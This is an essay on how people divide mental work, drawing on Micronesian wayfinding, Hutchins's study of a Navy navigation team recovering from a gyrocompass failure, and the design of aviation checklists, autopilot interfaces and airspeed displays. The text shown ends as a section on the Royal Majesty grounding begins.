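Sailors in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia crossed hundreds of miles of open ocean without using instruments or looking at a chart at sea. Other Pacific peoples also sailed between islands, but according to the essay *the triggerfish*, most of their methods disappeared after colonial contact, while the Micronesian methods survived into the twentieth century.

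The navigator steers by a star path, which Paulo (2019) describes as a series of stars that rise or set one after another at the same place on the horizon. When one star climbs too high to steer by, he uses the next. Points like this all around the horizon make up a star compass. According to *Navigation in the Western Carolines* (2011), a student first learns the points and then which ones lie opposite each other, so someone who knows the star point for the way out also knows the one for the way home.

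The navigator tracks distance using a third island, off to one side of the route and usually out of sight. Micronesians call this reference island *etak*, according to WordDisk's *Etak (navigation)*, which also cites the anthropologist Alfred Gell's view that the method is a way to encode dead reckoning.

Suppose a canoe sails 100 miles due west, and the reference island lies 50 miles north of the middle of the route. The island is to the north-west at the start and to the north-east by the end. If the star compass has 32 evenly spaced points, the island's direction has moved through eight of them, so the navigator can think of the voyage as eight stages. The first and last stages each cover about 17 miles, and the two middle ones about 10 each. He can't see the island pass a point, so he has to judge when it would have done so from the canoe's speed and the time elapsed.

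In *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, Hutchins explains why it helps these navigators to treat the canoe as stationary and the islands as moving. The stars are so far away that their rising points keep the same directions all along the route. If the navigator imagined the canoe moving across a fixed sea, he would have to move the whole star compass along with it. With the canoe at rest, the compass stays in place too, and only the islands have to move. Hutchins, who developed this account with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, never sailed with these navigators and says he cannot be sure it is right. The UC San Diego course guide adds that earlier European researchers misunderstood the system because they could not imagine navigating without their own units and frames of reference.

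Micronesian navigators also inherit much finished work. Someone had to discover which star path leads to each island and which third island makes a good reference. But most of this knowledge is in the navigator's memory. Levinson (2023), in *On Cognitive Artifacts*, defines simple cognitive artefacts as external objects that aid internal computation, and notes that not all cultures have many of them. An article in SAPIENS describes one made by Marshall Islanders, who are also Micronesian. It is a chart in which bamboo sticks represent currents, winds and swells, and cowrie shells represent groups of islands. Learning to navigate there still takes years, and ends with a test in which others take the blindfolded apprentice far out of sight of land.

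The comparison helps show how much the task itself dictates the division of work. Any method of navigation has to combine a direction, a distance and some knowledge of where places lie, but it doesn't need degrees, miles, a chart or a team. The choice of representation determines where people can divide the work. A bridge crew can split its work among several people because every intermediate result is a number or a pencil line, which one person can pass to another. A Carolinian navigator's sense of where the reference island has moved to is much harder to pass on partway through.

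A Navy ship in the open ocean also relies on a single navigator, which weakens this evidence. Time pressure near land may explain the size of the team better than the charts do, although the charts make it possible to respond to that pressure by adding people.

### Learning what no one could learn alone

Researchers can use a computer to simulate a small version of cultural inheritance, though they can't rerun the history of navigation as an experiment. In *Learning in the Cultural Process*, Hutchins and Hazlehurst (1990) imagined a band of people who live inland from the coast of southern California and gather shellfish when the tide is very low. Walking to the beach at the wrong time wastes effort. The best time is around a new or full moon, when the pulls of the sun and moon combine to produce the largest tides.

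Each simulated person is a small neural network whose task is to predict the tide from two numbers, which represent how much of the moon's left and right halves is visible. The tide is good when both halves are dark or both are lit, and poor when only one is lit. Neither half alone is enough to predict the tide, since a dark left half can mean a good tide (new moon) or a poor one (half moon), so the network has to learn how the two halves combine.

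Every generation has 20 members, and each of them goes through the same steps:

1. It starts with random connections and inherits nothing genetically.
2. It picks one artefact left by the previous generation. An artefact is a list of four phases of the moon, each with a tide beside it.
3. It studies this list for 3,000 trials.
4. It observes the real moon and tide together 260 times.
5. It writes its own list from what it has learned, leaves one untrained successor, and dies.

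An individual had almost no chance of learning the pattern from fewer than 1,800 direct observations alone, and each got only 260. The first generation also had nothing useful to read, so none of its members could predict the tide. But some did slightly better than others and made slightly better lists, and the next generation started from those lists. In the later generations of a run of about fifty, nearly everyone learned the pattern, although they were born with no more ability than the first generation.

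This result came from a run in which learners were more likely to choose lists written by successful predictors. When they chose at random, the community still improved, but more slowly and by less. Sometimes too many learners happened to study bad lists, and the community lost some of what it had known.

Hutchins and Hazlehurst call the simulation "quite primitive" and offer it as an illustration of a principle. It shows that a group can use artefacts to reach a solution that none of its members could reach in a lifetime, but not that a division of work can emerge in the same way, because the modellers designed the format that the generations filled in. They trained every learner in a shared language beforehand and decided that each list would cover the four main phases of the moon, which are exactly the cases that define the pattern.

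The wait also seems to have been unnecessary. The 20 members of a generation made 5,200 direct observations between them, and seven of them together made more than 1,800. If they could have pooled their observations, one learner might have had enough to find the pattern in the first generation. Hutchins and Hazlehurst did not test this, but knowledge in their model built up slowly partly because each generation could pass on only a short list of conclusions, and a designer could have changed that rule.

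### The argument from inheritance

The history of navigation can be turned into an argument against designing divisions of thinking:

1. A bridge team can split a fix into small, simple jobs because its tools already contain most of the solution.
2. Those tools took centuries to develop, and nobody planned them as a set.
3. If a solution took centuries to build up without a plan, nobody could have worked it out quickly from a description of the task.
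4. A new task has no such set of tools.

Therefore, nobody can simply design a clean division for a new task.

The first premise is well supported. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Bazerman observes that a sailor's mental work is much narrower than a formal breakdown of navigation would suggest. Someone working only from the mathematics would probably assign one sailor to solve the equations for the ship's position, but nobody on the *Palau* has to solve them.

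The second premise conflates the tools with the team. Some of the tools are centuries old, but a team that reports gyrocompass bearings by telephone can't be older than either device. Sperry tested his gyrocompass on the *Delaware* in 1911, so the arrangement that Hutchins studied in the 1980s was little more than seventy years old, though earlier crews may have shared the work in other ways. Shalizi also points out that the Navy has repeatedly redesigned its social system, which counts against the idea that the team grew without design.

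### Named people designed the parts

Mercator, Wright and Sperry each worked out a solution before anyone used it. Mercator designed his map of 1569 to meet a precise requirement, that a constant course should appear as a straight line, and its title states that he adapted it for navigators. Sailors still use his projection more than 450 years later.

Latour would answer that such people did not work alone either. He argues in the symposium that discoveries belong to whole communities and their instruments, and that historians of science have found much the same among famous discoverers as Hutchins found among sailors. Bond's discovery fits this argument well. He recognised the formula because two tables that other people had calculated for different purposes happened to contain the same numbers.

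The makers of later tools also knew what their tools had to fit. Charts already showed true north and compasses already had degrees, so a gyrocompass could go straight into use if it pointed to true north and had a scale in degrees. The notes *artifacts* paraphrase Hutchins as saying that each tool creates the environment for the others. Nobody planned the whole set, but each designer could treat the existing tools as a specification. The second premise still holds to the extent that people with a new task can design parts but have less information about which ones will fit together.

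### The slow history may have had other causes

The delays in developing navigation often had nothing to do with how to share the work, although the third premise assumes that navigation took centuries because it was hard to divide. Wright's table, for example, required someone to add up thousands of secants, which a computer now does in an instant. Similarly, Foucault had the idea for the gyrocompass about half a century before anyone made one that worked at sea, and a practical version needed a motor to keep the wheel spinning.

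The chip log is harder to explain this way, because wood, rope and sandglasses were in use at sea long before Bourne described the log in 1574. Perhaps sailors who knew their routes in days' sail had little use for a speed in miles per hour until they began long voyages across unfamiliar oceans. Or perhaps nobody had thought of speed as something to count, in which case the hard part was finding the right representation.

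Habit also caused delays. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Hutchins points out that people who already know how to do a task with one technology may resist a replacement because learning takes a lot of effort. This may help explain why the plain chart lasted so long after Wright's table. But slow adoption is not evidence that a solution was hard to find.

So the third premise is too strong, and the conclusion doesn't follow. The chip log still supports a narrower premise: a representation that makes the jobs simple can be hard to find even when all the materials are at hand. We can't tell from history alone how hard it then is to divide the work among people, because the tools and the crews changed together over generations. A crew that loses one of its instruments gives better evidence, because it has to divide the work again immediately with the tools it has left.

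## What happened when the gyrocompass failed and the work had to be divided anew?

Hutchins opens *Cognition in the Wild* with the *Palau* returning to San Diego after several days at sea. The crew had just been through two frustrating hours of engineering drills. The ship was making about 10 knots in the narrow channel between Ballast Point and North Island when a breakdown in the engineering plant put the gyrocompass out of action. At that speed it covered about 1,000 yards between fixes, so the navigation team had no time to stop and plan a new way of working. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Latour contrasts navigators, who have to finish their calculations even when the ship has no steam, with the shoppers the anthropologist Jean Lave studied, who give up on a sum they can't do.

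Hutchins happened to be on the bridge recording video. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991), he argues that the team arrived at the sort of arrangement one would hope for from a designer, although nobody had thought out how to divide the work. He uses the incident to question the common assumption that work is organised either by an outside designer or by the group's members thinking it over and deciding on a change.

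### The addition that the gyrocompass had been doing

The Navy expects gyrocompasses to fail now and then. According to *Gyrocompass Error*, a page of Navy training text, one power failure can make the whole system useless, and all naval ships have an alarm for it. The navigator then uses the magnetic compass, which needs no electricity. *Compasses*, a chapter of the standard US handbook, describes backup as the magnetic compass's usual role on many large ships.

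The magnetic compass shows which way the ship is heading, but it does not drive the scales on the bridge wings. Without a scale that stays lined up with true north, a bearing taker can only measure a landmark's direction relative to the ship's bow. *USCG Cable Ship Pequot*, an account of a Coast Guard vessel, describes a sight with two scales, a moving compass card for true bearings and a fixed ring around it for relative bearings.

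Someone then has to convert each relative bearing into a true bearing before the plotter can use it. Hutchins gives the rule as

TB = C + D + V + RB,

where TB is the true bearing and the other four terms are as follows.

| Term | What it is | Where the crew finds it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass heading (C) | The direction of the bow, as the magnetic compass shows it | The compass at the helm | Whenever the ship turns |
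| Deviation (D) | The compass's error from its magnetic surroundings on the ship | A card posted near the compass | Whenever the ship turns |
| Variation (V) | The angle between magnetic north and true north | The chart | Hardly at all within one harbour |
| Relative bearing (RB) | The landmark's direction, clockwise from the bow | The sight on the bridge wing | With every sighting |

Deviation and variation are positive if east and negative if west. If the total reaches 360° or more, the navigator subtracts 360°.

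Suppose the compass heading is 040°, the deviation is 2° east and the variation is 14° east. The ship's true heading is

40 + 2 + 14 = 056°.

If the bearing takers report relative bearings of 100°, 200° and 310°, the true bearings are

56 + 100 = 156°,
56 + 200 = 256°,
56 + 310 = 366°, which is 006°.

To plot three landmarks, a sailor who works out each bearing from the beginning does three additions per landmark, or nine in all. If he finds the true heading once and reuses it, he needs two additions for the heading and one for each landmark, or five in all. For *n* landmarks, the first method takes 3*n* additions and the second takes *n* + 2, so the second method saves more additions as the number of landmarks grows.

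The shorter method works only if the same heading applies to all three sightings. If the ship is turning at 1° per second, a relative bearing taken four seconds late is 4° out, even if the ship has hardly moved. Someone therefore has to read the helm's compass at the same moment as the sailors on the wings take their bearings. With the gyrocompass running, turning doesn't cause this error, because the scale in the sight stays pointed at true north while the ship turns. The gyrocompass had in effect been adding the heading and its corrections continuously, and the sailors had never had to divide that work among themselves.

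### The search

At first the team left out deviation. By Hutchins's count, it worked through 38 lines of position, or nearly 13 fixes at three lines each, with various versions of TB = C + V + RB before anyone noticed the missing term. The team also kept changing the order of the terms, and UC San Diego's guide to the chapter reports that it tried 13 different orderings. That is a large share of the possibilities, since three numbers can be added in only six orders and four numbers in 24.

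Adding the numbers in any order gives the same total, but the order affects when a sailor can start, how much he has to remember or write down, and whether he can reuse part of the sum. In Hutchins's analysis, the order depended on which numbers were available to each person at the time. The helm, the chart table and the bridge wings each supplied part of the sum, at different times.

An invented case shows how this could produce the efficient method without anyone aiming for it. A sailor has the compass heading (40) and both corrections (2 and 14) but is still waiting for the first relative bearing. While he waits, he adds the three numbers and writes 56 on his pad. He then adds each of the three bearings to 56 as it comes in. This takes five additions instead of nine, although he only meant to use a few idle seconds. If the first bearing, 100, had reached him before the heading, he might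 have added 40, 2 and 14 to it in turn. He would still have got the right answer, 156, but he would not have had 56 written down to reuse for the next landmark.

Such a habit could easily last, because once the sailor has 56 on paper, going back to separate sums would mean extra work for him and a longer wait for the plotter. They can keep using the new order without knowing why it is better.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* describes the search as "rather chaotic" and says that it covered both the computation and the social organisation. The crew was changing what to add and, at the same time, who should add it. This is risky because anyone who takes over a term has to be sure that his colleague has dropped it. In the example, every bearing will be 14° too high if the recorder and the plotter both add the variation, and 14° too low if each leaves it to the other.

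Nobody adding up the available numbers would have noticed that deviation was missing, because C + V + RB still gives a plausible bearing. The fix triangle was the only routine check that could expose the mistake, and it may not have done so at first. Deviation varies with the ship's heading, so leaving it out may cause an error of half a degree on one heading and several degrees on another.

If the three landmarks in the example are 2,000 yards from the ship and the team leaves out a 2° deviation, the bearings become 154°, 254° and 004°, and the lines form a triangle with sides of about 183, 344 and 360 yards. With a deviation of half a degree, the sides would be about 46, 86 and 90 yards, an error a plotter might blame on the difficulty of reading a new scale. Hutchins reports that the triangles on the *Palau* were growing when the plotter began to look for the cause.

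### "Add three to everything"

The plotter complained to a colleague about the huge triangles and said he was trying to work out which line was off. The team tested at least one possible source of error for each of the three lines, without success.

He was asking the wrong question, because all three lines were off. As with a single misread bearing, he couldn't tell this from the triangle. In the example, the ship's true position is inside the triangle, about 70 yards from each line. Several changes would make the three lines meet at a point, but only one would put that point at the ship's true position.

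| Change to the plotted bearings | Do the lines meet? | Distance of the new fix from the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Add about 5° to the first bearing only | Yes | 122 yards |
| Add about 10° to the second bearing only | Yes | 270 yards |
| Add about 5° to the third bearing only | Yes | 109 yards |
| Add 2° to all three | Yes | 0 yards |

In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins uses the video to describe the plotter's next few seconds of work. The plotter laid his protractor, the hoey, roughly along the line for one landmark and turned it slightly clockwise, which made the triangle smaller. He did the same for the second landmark. Then he said the third bearing, 120, to himself, picked up the hoey and began pushing its arm towards that number. Before he had finished setting it, he drew a sharp breath, put the tool down and looked up from the chart.

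The plotter said to himself, "I know what he's doing!" He went to the helm, consulted the deviation card, and came back saying that they should add three to everything. The recorder asked whether this was because they were now taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of the ship's heading. He replotted the three lines with 3° added to each and got a small triangle.

The team then included deviation in its sums and gradually became able to plot accurate positions again. In the symposium, Bazerman writes that the improvised procedures settled rapidly into new regularities. "Rapidly" is a fair description of the settling itself, but only if we leave out the 38 lines that came before it.

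### Thinking with a plotting tool

Hutchins later admitted that his 1995 analysis of the incident failed to explain how the plotter found the missing term. The analysis followed the sums, which gave no sign that the plotter was getting close. A grant from the Santa Fe Institute let Hutchins digitise his recordings and look again at how the team coped with disturbances. His main hypothesis, reported in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, was that the team could adapt partly because of the way navigators use their bodies.

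The recordings showed navigators representing a line of position in five ways:

- by looking at the chart and imagining the line
- by drawing it with a finger in the air, about half a metre above the chart
- by tracing it with a finger on or very near the paper
- by laying the hoey roughly in place and moving it about
- by setting the hoey exactly and drawing the line in pencil

Only the last is officially part of plotting a fix. The others take less effort and leave no mark, so a navigator can use them to try out a line without committing the team to it. The plotter used the fourth when he turned the two lines clockwise.

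Hutchins thinks these movements helped lead to the discovery. Turning the hoey's arm clockwise moves it towards larger numbers on the scale, and the plotter had improved two lines by turning them clockwise, eight and three seconds earlier. In Hutchins's account, the plotter still had that movement in mind as he set the third bearing, so he saw the arm moving to a number slightly above 120. This gave him the idea of adding a small amount to every bearing, a correction that navigators know as deviation.

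The video supports part of this story. It shows the two clockwise turns, the spoken number and the moment when the plotter stopped. It doesn't show where the arm was on the scale at that moment or whether he had read any of the numbers. Hutchins says he is speculating when he claims that the clockwise movement stayed active in the plotter's mind and merged with what the plotter saw on the scale. He also concedes that the final step, from a small correction to deviation, can't be seen.

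The clockwise turns alone couldn't show the plotter whether all three bearings shared an error or only one was wrong. In the worked example, where the landmarks lie all around the ship, turning any one of the three lines clockwise shrinks the triangle, but the same would be true if the bearing taker had misread a single bearing as too low. The deviation card could distinguish the two cases because it had been compiled independently of these bearings. It gave a correction of 3°, and when the plotter applied it, the lines came together.

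A simpler possible explanation is that the plotter remembered the full formula and realised which part of it the others were leaving out. His first words were about what "he" was doing, which suggests that he had a mistake in a colleague's sum in mind, and he had probably done that colleague's job himself. The recording fits both this explanation and the bodily one, and both may be true.

Hutchins's broader suggestion doesn't depend on which is right. He points out that a formal description of the task would treat such movements as irrelevant, although the freedom to handle the tools in different ways may help people adapt when their routine breaks down. If so, a designer who provided only for the official way of plotting could remove a freedom the crew would need in an emergency.

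### Did the organisation find the answer first?

Hutchins attributes some parts of the team's response to conscious reflection and others to individuals adjusting to what looked to them like local demands. The discovery of deviation seems to have come from reflection, since the plotter looked for a cause, consulted the card and explained the correction. Hutchins's main example of local adjustment is the way the crew divided the mental work.

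His argument about this division can be set out in four steps:

1. The members kept changing which terms they added, and in what order, until they settled into a stable arrangement.
2. Each of them changed what he did because of the numbers and demands in front of him at the time.
3. No one was guided by a picture of how the whole team's work should fit together.
4. The arrangement therefore existed before any member knew of it.

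Hutchins concludes that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any participant discovered it. He allows that the participants may have recognised and learned it afterwards.

The argument depends only on the claim that a group can follow an efficient pattern before any member could describe it, like the walkers on the lawn. The organisation doesn't need to have thoughts of its own. Whether this happened matters more than whether "discovered" is the right word for it.

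The recorder's question about the extra three degrees shows that a team member can do his part of a new procedure correctly while misunderstanding why it works. He was ready to add the three degrees for the wrong reason, and his sums would still have been correct. But the plotter had just worked out and announced the procedure, so this example doesn't show that a division of work can arise when nobody understands it.

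The third step is the hardest to establish, because Hutchins had to infer what people were thinking from what they said and did. A recording in which nobody describes a plan doesn't prove that nobody had one, particularly when everyone is busy. His later work makes this worry more serious. If the plotter could reach a major insight without leaving any sign of it in the preceding sums, a colleague could equally well have realised that the true heading was worth working out once, and started doing it.

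The recording contains no stated plan, which supports Hutchins more strongly on the division of work than on the arithmetic. One person can improve the arithmetic without telling anyone, but a new division of work requires at least two people to act differently. If one sailor had planned it, he would normally have had to tell the others, and the recording would contain his instructions. This evidence still isn't conclusive, because a plotter can reorganise his colleagues by changing what he asks them for. A request such as "Give me the heading first" sounds like a response to a local need even if he has a plan.

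*Organizing Work by Adaptation* therefore makes a good case that local adjustment produced much of the new arrangement, but "clearly" is too strong. Asking each member separately, soon afterwards, who had added what would have been a useful check. If they gave different or incomplete accounts of an arrangement they had all followed, it would be hard to believe that any of them had designed it.

### What the team did not have to invent

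The search was also small, because the breakdown affected only one stage of the fix cycle, between the sighting of a landmark and the drawing of its line. The bearing takers still took sights, the recorder still kept the log, and the plotter still drew lines on the same chart with the same hoey. The formula was standard in navigation, and the deviation card was posted near the compass. Bazerman stresses how much such inherited structure limits what a crew can improvise.

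The number of possible arrangements is modest, even counting who does what. If any of three people could do each of the three additions for a bearing, there would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to share them. Multiplied by the 24 possible orders of the terms, that makes 648 arrangements, many of which differ in ways that hardly matter. The sailors needed to find only one that was fast enough and gave the right answer, even if it wasn't the best.

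They also learned quickly when something was holding up the work, because a sailor who lacks a number notices that he is waiting for it and can ask for it or find it himself. These delays show people where the division of work is awkward. They don't show whether the answer is right, which the team could judge only from the finished fix. Nobody was waiting for the deviation, which may explain why local adjustment could improve the order of the additions but left deviation out for so long.

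The case weakens the argument from inheritance, which is that nobody can produce a good division of thinking quickly because such divisions take a long time to develop. The *Palau*'s team found a workable division during a single emergency, but it could do so because it had inherited almost everything else, including a way to tell that its answers were wrong. A team that also had to discover the formula, or that had no third line to check the other two, would have faced a very different problem.

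The incident is also limited as evidence that evolved divisions of work are better than designed ones, because it is a single case, with no second team that faced the same failure with a prepared procedure. This crew recovered, but we can't tell how often other crews fail to, or how much sooner this one would have got good fixes again with a plan.

A printed worksheet would have helped. It could have had spaces for the compass heading, deviation, variation and true heading, followed by a row for each landmark. The empty space for deviation would have prompted someone to look at the card, and the layout would have led the crew to work out the true heading only once. The designer would have needed to know the formula and count the additions, and the Navy could have done this work ashore.

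A worksheet reminds people only of the numbers its designer thought to include. On Emirates flight 407, the flight plan had no set place for the speed that could have shown that the weight was wrong. A worksheet would also have left the *Palau*'s crew to decide, while the ship moved up the channel, who should fetch each number and who should fill in each space. The people on watch could probably have settled that better than someone ashore, because they knew who was free and who was standing near the helm.

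## What happens when bridges and cockpits are redesigned on purpose?

Airlines have long given their crews the kind of prompt sheet that the *Palau* lacked. US regulations require a cockpit check procedure for each type of aircraft, designed so that crew members don't have to remember what to check. Someone decides in advance what the crew must check and in what order, so the history of checklists gives some idea of how well a planned division of thinking works.

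### A century of checklists

The US Air Service used checklists in 1920, although popular histories trace them to 1935, when a prototype Boeing bomber crashed because its crew had taken off with the control surfaces locked. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) quote the 1920 checklists, which included an instruction not to trust any altitude instrument. They guess that the first checklist came from a pilot who climbed out of his aircraft and realised he could no longer remember every step. They also found a 1943 bomber checklist very similar in design to those of modern airliners.

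For most of that time, hardly anyone studied how to design a checklist. In 1969, after a Boeing 707 crashed while taking off without flaps, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for a review of airline checklists to ensure that each one reminded the crew of every critical item just before take-off. In the late 1980s, the misuse of checklists contributed to three more crashes within 15 months. In two of them, at Detroit and Dallas–Fort Worth, the crews had not extended the flaps or slats.

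Human factors specialist Earl Wiener testified in the Detroit inquiry that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. The NTSB then asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find out whether some ways of presenting a checklist led to better performance. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) traces two NASA reports to these recommendations, Degani and Wiener's in 1990 and one on typography in 1992. Both came more than twenty years after the 1969 recommendation.

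Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one airline on 72 flights, without telling the crews what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They chose not to analyze the reports statistically, because most described what had happened to the aircraft but not which checklist error had led to it.

They began with the printed checklist, which reminds the crew what to do but doesn't record its progress. The other devices they describe record different amounts of that progress.

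| Device | Marks the current item | Keeps skipped items in view |
|---|---|---|
| Paper card | No | No |
| Paper scroll behind a window with a marker line | Yes | No |
| Panel with slides that cover completed items | Yes | Yes |
| Lit panel with a switch for each item | Yes | Yes |

The difference matters when someone interrupts the crew. According to Flight Safety Foundation guidance, pilots often skip items because something has disrupted the normal flow of their work. With a card, they have to remember which item came last. If they misremember, they may repeat an item, which takes a few seconds, or skip one, which can be fatal if it is the flaps. A panel with slides keeps the uncompleted items visible. Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has an electronic checklist that also marks completed items and senses the position of some controls.

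Degani and Wiener came to see the card as the "outer shell" of a problem whose core lay in the ideas behind the card's design and the social conditions that led some pilots to misuse or skip it. Pilots run the normal checklist on every flight, so it can come to feel like a nuisance, whereas they rarely need the emergency checklist and know how much depends on it.

A checklist also has several designers. The manufacturer writes the first version, the FAA's inspector and the airline shape it, and mergers bring together crews who use different checklists. In a 1994 report on procedures, Degani and Wiener distinguished what an airline prescribes from what its pilots do. They treated a persistent gap between the two as a reason to examine the procedure as well as the pilots.

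Emergency checklists are harder to design because their designers get little feedback from ordinary flights. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* draws on interviews, simulator observations and the checklists themselves. It reports that many of the developers' expectations about how crews would use the checklists did not match real emergencies. The crew that ditched an Airbus in the Hudson River in 2009 used a checklist that Airbus had designed for the loss of both engines at cruising altitude. They lost theirs at about 3,000 feet and got through roughly a third of the checklist.

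### Two designs that added a check

Procedures can also change who sees what. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins describes a procedure that a major airline introduced in the late 1980s because crews too often flew past or drifted from their assigned altitude. One pilot sets the new altitude in a window on the autopilot's control panel, announces it, and points at the window until the other pilot reads the number aloud.

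By Hutchins's count, this gives the crew eight chances to catch an error instead of four. The second pilot reads the setting itself, so he can catch a slip of the hand that he would miss if he only repeated his colleague's words. He has usually heard the controller too, so he can compare the number with his own memory. Pointing keeps the first pilot from moving on before his colleague has looked. But if both pilots misheard the controller in the same way, none of the eight comparisons would help. Hutchins lists the procedure among aviation's successes but gives no figures for how much it reduced errors.

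His other main example is a display. Suppose an aircraft at 35,000 feet has to be at 11,000 feet when it reaches a point 80 nautical miles ahead, and its speed over the ground is 480 knots. In an older airliner, the pilot works out that he will cover 8 miles a minute and has 10 minutes to lose 24,000 feet, so he needs to descend at

24,000 ÷ 10 = 2,400 feet per minute.

On newer Boeing aircraft, the moving map shows a green arc where the aircraft will reach the altitude the pilot has set. For example, if the pilot descends at 2,000 feet per minute, the arc lies 16 miles beyond the point where the aircraft must reach that altitude, and at 3,000 feet per minute it lies 16 miles short. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls on or before the point, without doing any arithmetic.

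The controller's instruction isn't in the computer, and the pilot doesn't calculate the rate, with each supplying part of the answer. The arc appears on both pilots' maps, so the second pilot can follow the descent without asking. This division of work was designed deliberately, and like the speed bugs, it lets the crew judge by eye.

### An autopilot built in layers

Hutchins needed such examples because he was trying to replace a much less successful part of the cockpit. An autopilot mode links a target, such as a speed or a path, to a means of reaching it, such as raising the nose or changing the engines' thrust. According to Hutchins, in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, the Boeing 747-400 has seven modes for turning, nine for pitch and five for thrust. That allows

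7 × 9 × 5 = 315

combinations, of which about 60 actually occur.

Some airlines responded by using less of the system. United's training centre left out one set of vertical modes, and Southwest put metal covers over two of the switches. Hutchins also cites a survey that found 184 reports from 1990 to 1994 in which the automation had surprised a crew.

Hutchins saw why during more than 300 hours of observing cockpits. One departure from San Diego required aircraft to stay at or below 8,000 feet for a while to protect military airspace. On one flight, the controller lifted the limit and cleared the aircraft to 14,000 feet. The crew set 14,000 in the altitude window, where both pilots could see it, but the flight computer still held the old limit on a page of text, so the aircraft began to level off at 8,000 feet. Hutchins watched five crews fly this departure in Boeing 757s, and the automation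 surprised three of them in this way.

The pilots could see one plan while the aircraft followed another. Hutchins attributes this to manufacturers adding new functions over the years without integrating them. He counts at least ten ways of expressing the flight path in a modern cockpit, including spoken instructions, switch positions, abbreviations and maps, and calls the result a "tower of babel".

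This history counts against any general preference for evolved divisions of work. Engineers had kept each layer of the autopilot because it was useful, and nobody had planned the whole system. The *Palau*'s tools developed the same way, but its charts and compasses shared standard units and had been refined over centuries, while most of the autopilot's layers were added within a few decades.

### Hutchins designs a replacement

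Hutchins designed a prototype, the Integrated Mode Management Interface, to replace the panel where pilots select modes. It showed the current mode, the available alternatives and their likely effects on one touch screen. His main principle was that differences that matter to a pilot's decisions should be easy to see.

He trained on the aircraft, interviewed pilots and analysed the names of the modes to find out which differences mattered. He also asked pilots to compare modes in groups of three and judge how similar they were. Their answers suggested that they sorted modes mainly by who or what had set the target, and by whether the aircraft's pitch was controlling speed or path. The screen showed each of these distinctions with a separate visual feature.

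| What the pilot needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Did the crew or the flight computer set the target? | An icon outside or between the speed and altitude scales |
| Is the target a speed or a path? | An icon beside the speed scale or the altitude scale |
| Does the nose or the thrust control it? | An icon shaped like an aircraft or an engine |
| Is the mode in use, waiting to start, or available? | Solid green, solid white or a blue outline |

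This layout also shows that the engines run at a set thrust when the autopilot holds the speed by raising and lowering the nose, but have to control the speed when the autopilot uses the nose to hold a path. Hutchins had seen a first officer press the speed button five times without effect, because the mode he was in already controlled the speed. The prototype shows only the modes that the pilot can select.

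He also changed how pilots physically select a mode. On the 747-400, a pilot presses a button to make the aircraft turn to the heading marked by a pointer on the map. If the pointer is behind the aircraft, it is out of view, and the aircraft may start an unwanted turn. On the prototype, the map expands to keep the pointer visible, and the pilot has to touch the pointer to select the mode, which makes the pilot look at where the aircraft will turn.

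The team installed a working version in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They checked on paper whether it could represent each of 102 actions and display changes from a simulated flight. Next, they planned to have 747-400 pilots fly the same route from San Francisco to Los Angeles with both interfaces, in situations that had caused trouble on real flights.

It is unclear whether Hutchins's team ran the head-to-head comparison. His final report says that preliminary tests began in the summer of 1995, that the simulators went out of service that autumn, and that the grant ended before they returned, so it offers predictions instead of results. His UCSD project page, *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, says that the team ran the comparison but doesn't give the outcome.

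The prototype is therefore good evidence that field studies can lead to specific designs, but not that those designs work better. Even a completed comparison would have needed careful interpretation, because a flight built around the old panel's known weaknesses favours the new one. Hutchins also worried that pilots might touch the wrong icon in turbulence, and he thought his display looked too busy. Airliners still have physical mode panels, but the prototype's side view of the flight path was an early example of a kind of display that manufacturers later adopted.

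### From the dial to the tape

While Hutchins was working on the autopilot, manufacturers were replacing the airspeed dial he had studied in the MD-80. Aircraft such as the 747-400 show speed on a tape, a vertical strip of numbers that slides past a box containing the current speed. The flight computer calculates the landing speeds from the aircraft's weight. Once the crew confirms the landing flap setting, markers for those speeds appear on the tape, so nobody has to search a booklet or slide speed bugs around a dial.

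Pilots no longer have to hold the numbers in memory while setting the bugs, which was the hardest part of the old routine. The markers can also have labels, which the old bugs could not. But pilots can no longer compare two separately set dials. Two screens that take their landing speeds from one computer will normally agree, even if someone has entered the wrong weight.

Newer tapes partly make up for this with a coloured band that marks speeds close to a stall. On Boeing aircraft, the stall warning uses sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, so it can reveal a landing speed much too low for the aircraft's real weight.

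The tape also changed what a pilot can see at a glance. Hutchins reports that tapes of the period showed a range of 120 knots, centred on the current speed. With the speeds from his MD-80 example, a pilot flying at 227 knots would see from 167 to 287, which includes the marker at 177 but not those at 152 and 128. On the dial, all four bugs were always in view, and the needle's position showed whether the aircraft was fast or slow even to a pilot who was looking elsewhere. A tape looks much the same at any speed, so the pilot has to read the number.

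Pilots complained about the tapes but couldn't say exactly what was wrong. Hutchins thinks they missed having these visual cues, which the designers had removed without realizing it. He reports that investigators linked at least one fatal accident to pilots losing track of their speed while using a digital tape, but he doesn't identify the accident or compare accident rates.

Boeing offered one solution on its later 737s, a round dial with labelled markers drawn on a screen. Hutchins expected pilots to like it but objected that copying the old instrument didn't help anyone improve the tape. In his prototype, the tape always ran from stalling speed to maximum speed, and a box moved up and down it. A pilot could see from the box's position whether the aircraft was fast or slow.

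This design may have a drawback that Hutchins doesn't discuss. The range changes with the flap setting, so the number of knots per inch of tape changes too. A marker of fixed size could no longer show when the aircraft was within five knots of its target, as the salmon bug did. The designer would have to notice that pilots used the bug this way and adjust the marker's size to preserve that use.

### The *Royal Majesty* and the missing triangle

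On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on shoals east of Nantucket, Massachusetts, with about 1,500 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, and its officers thought it was about 17 miles farther east.

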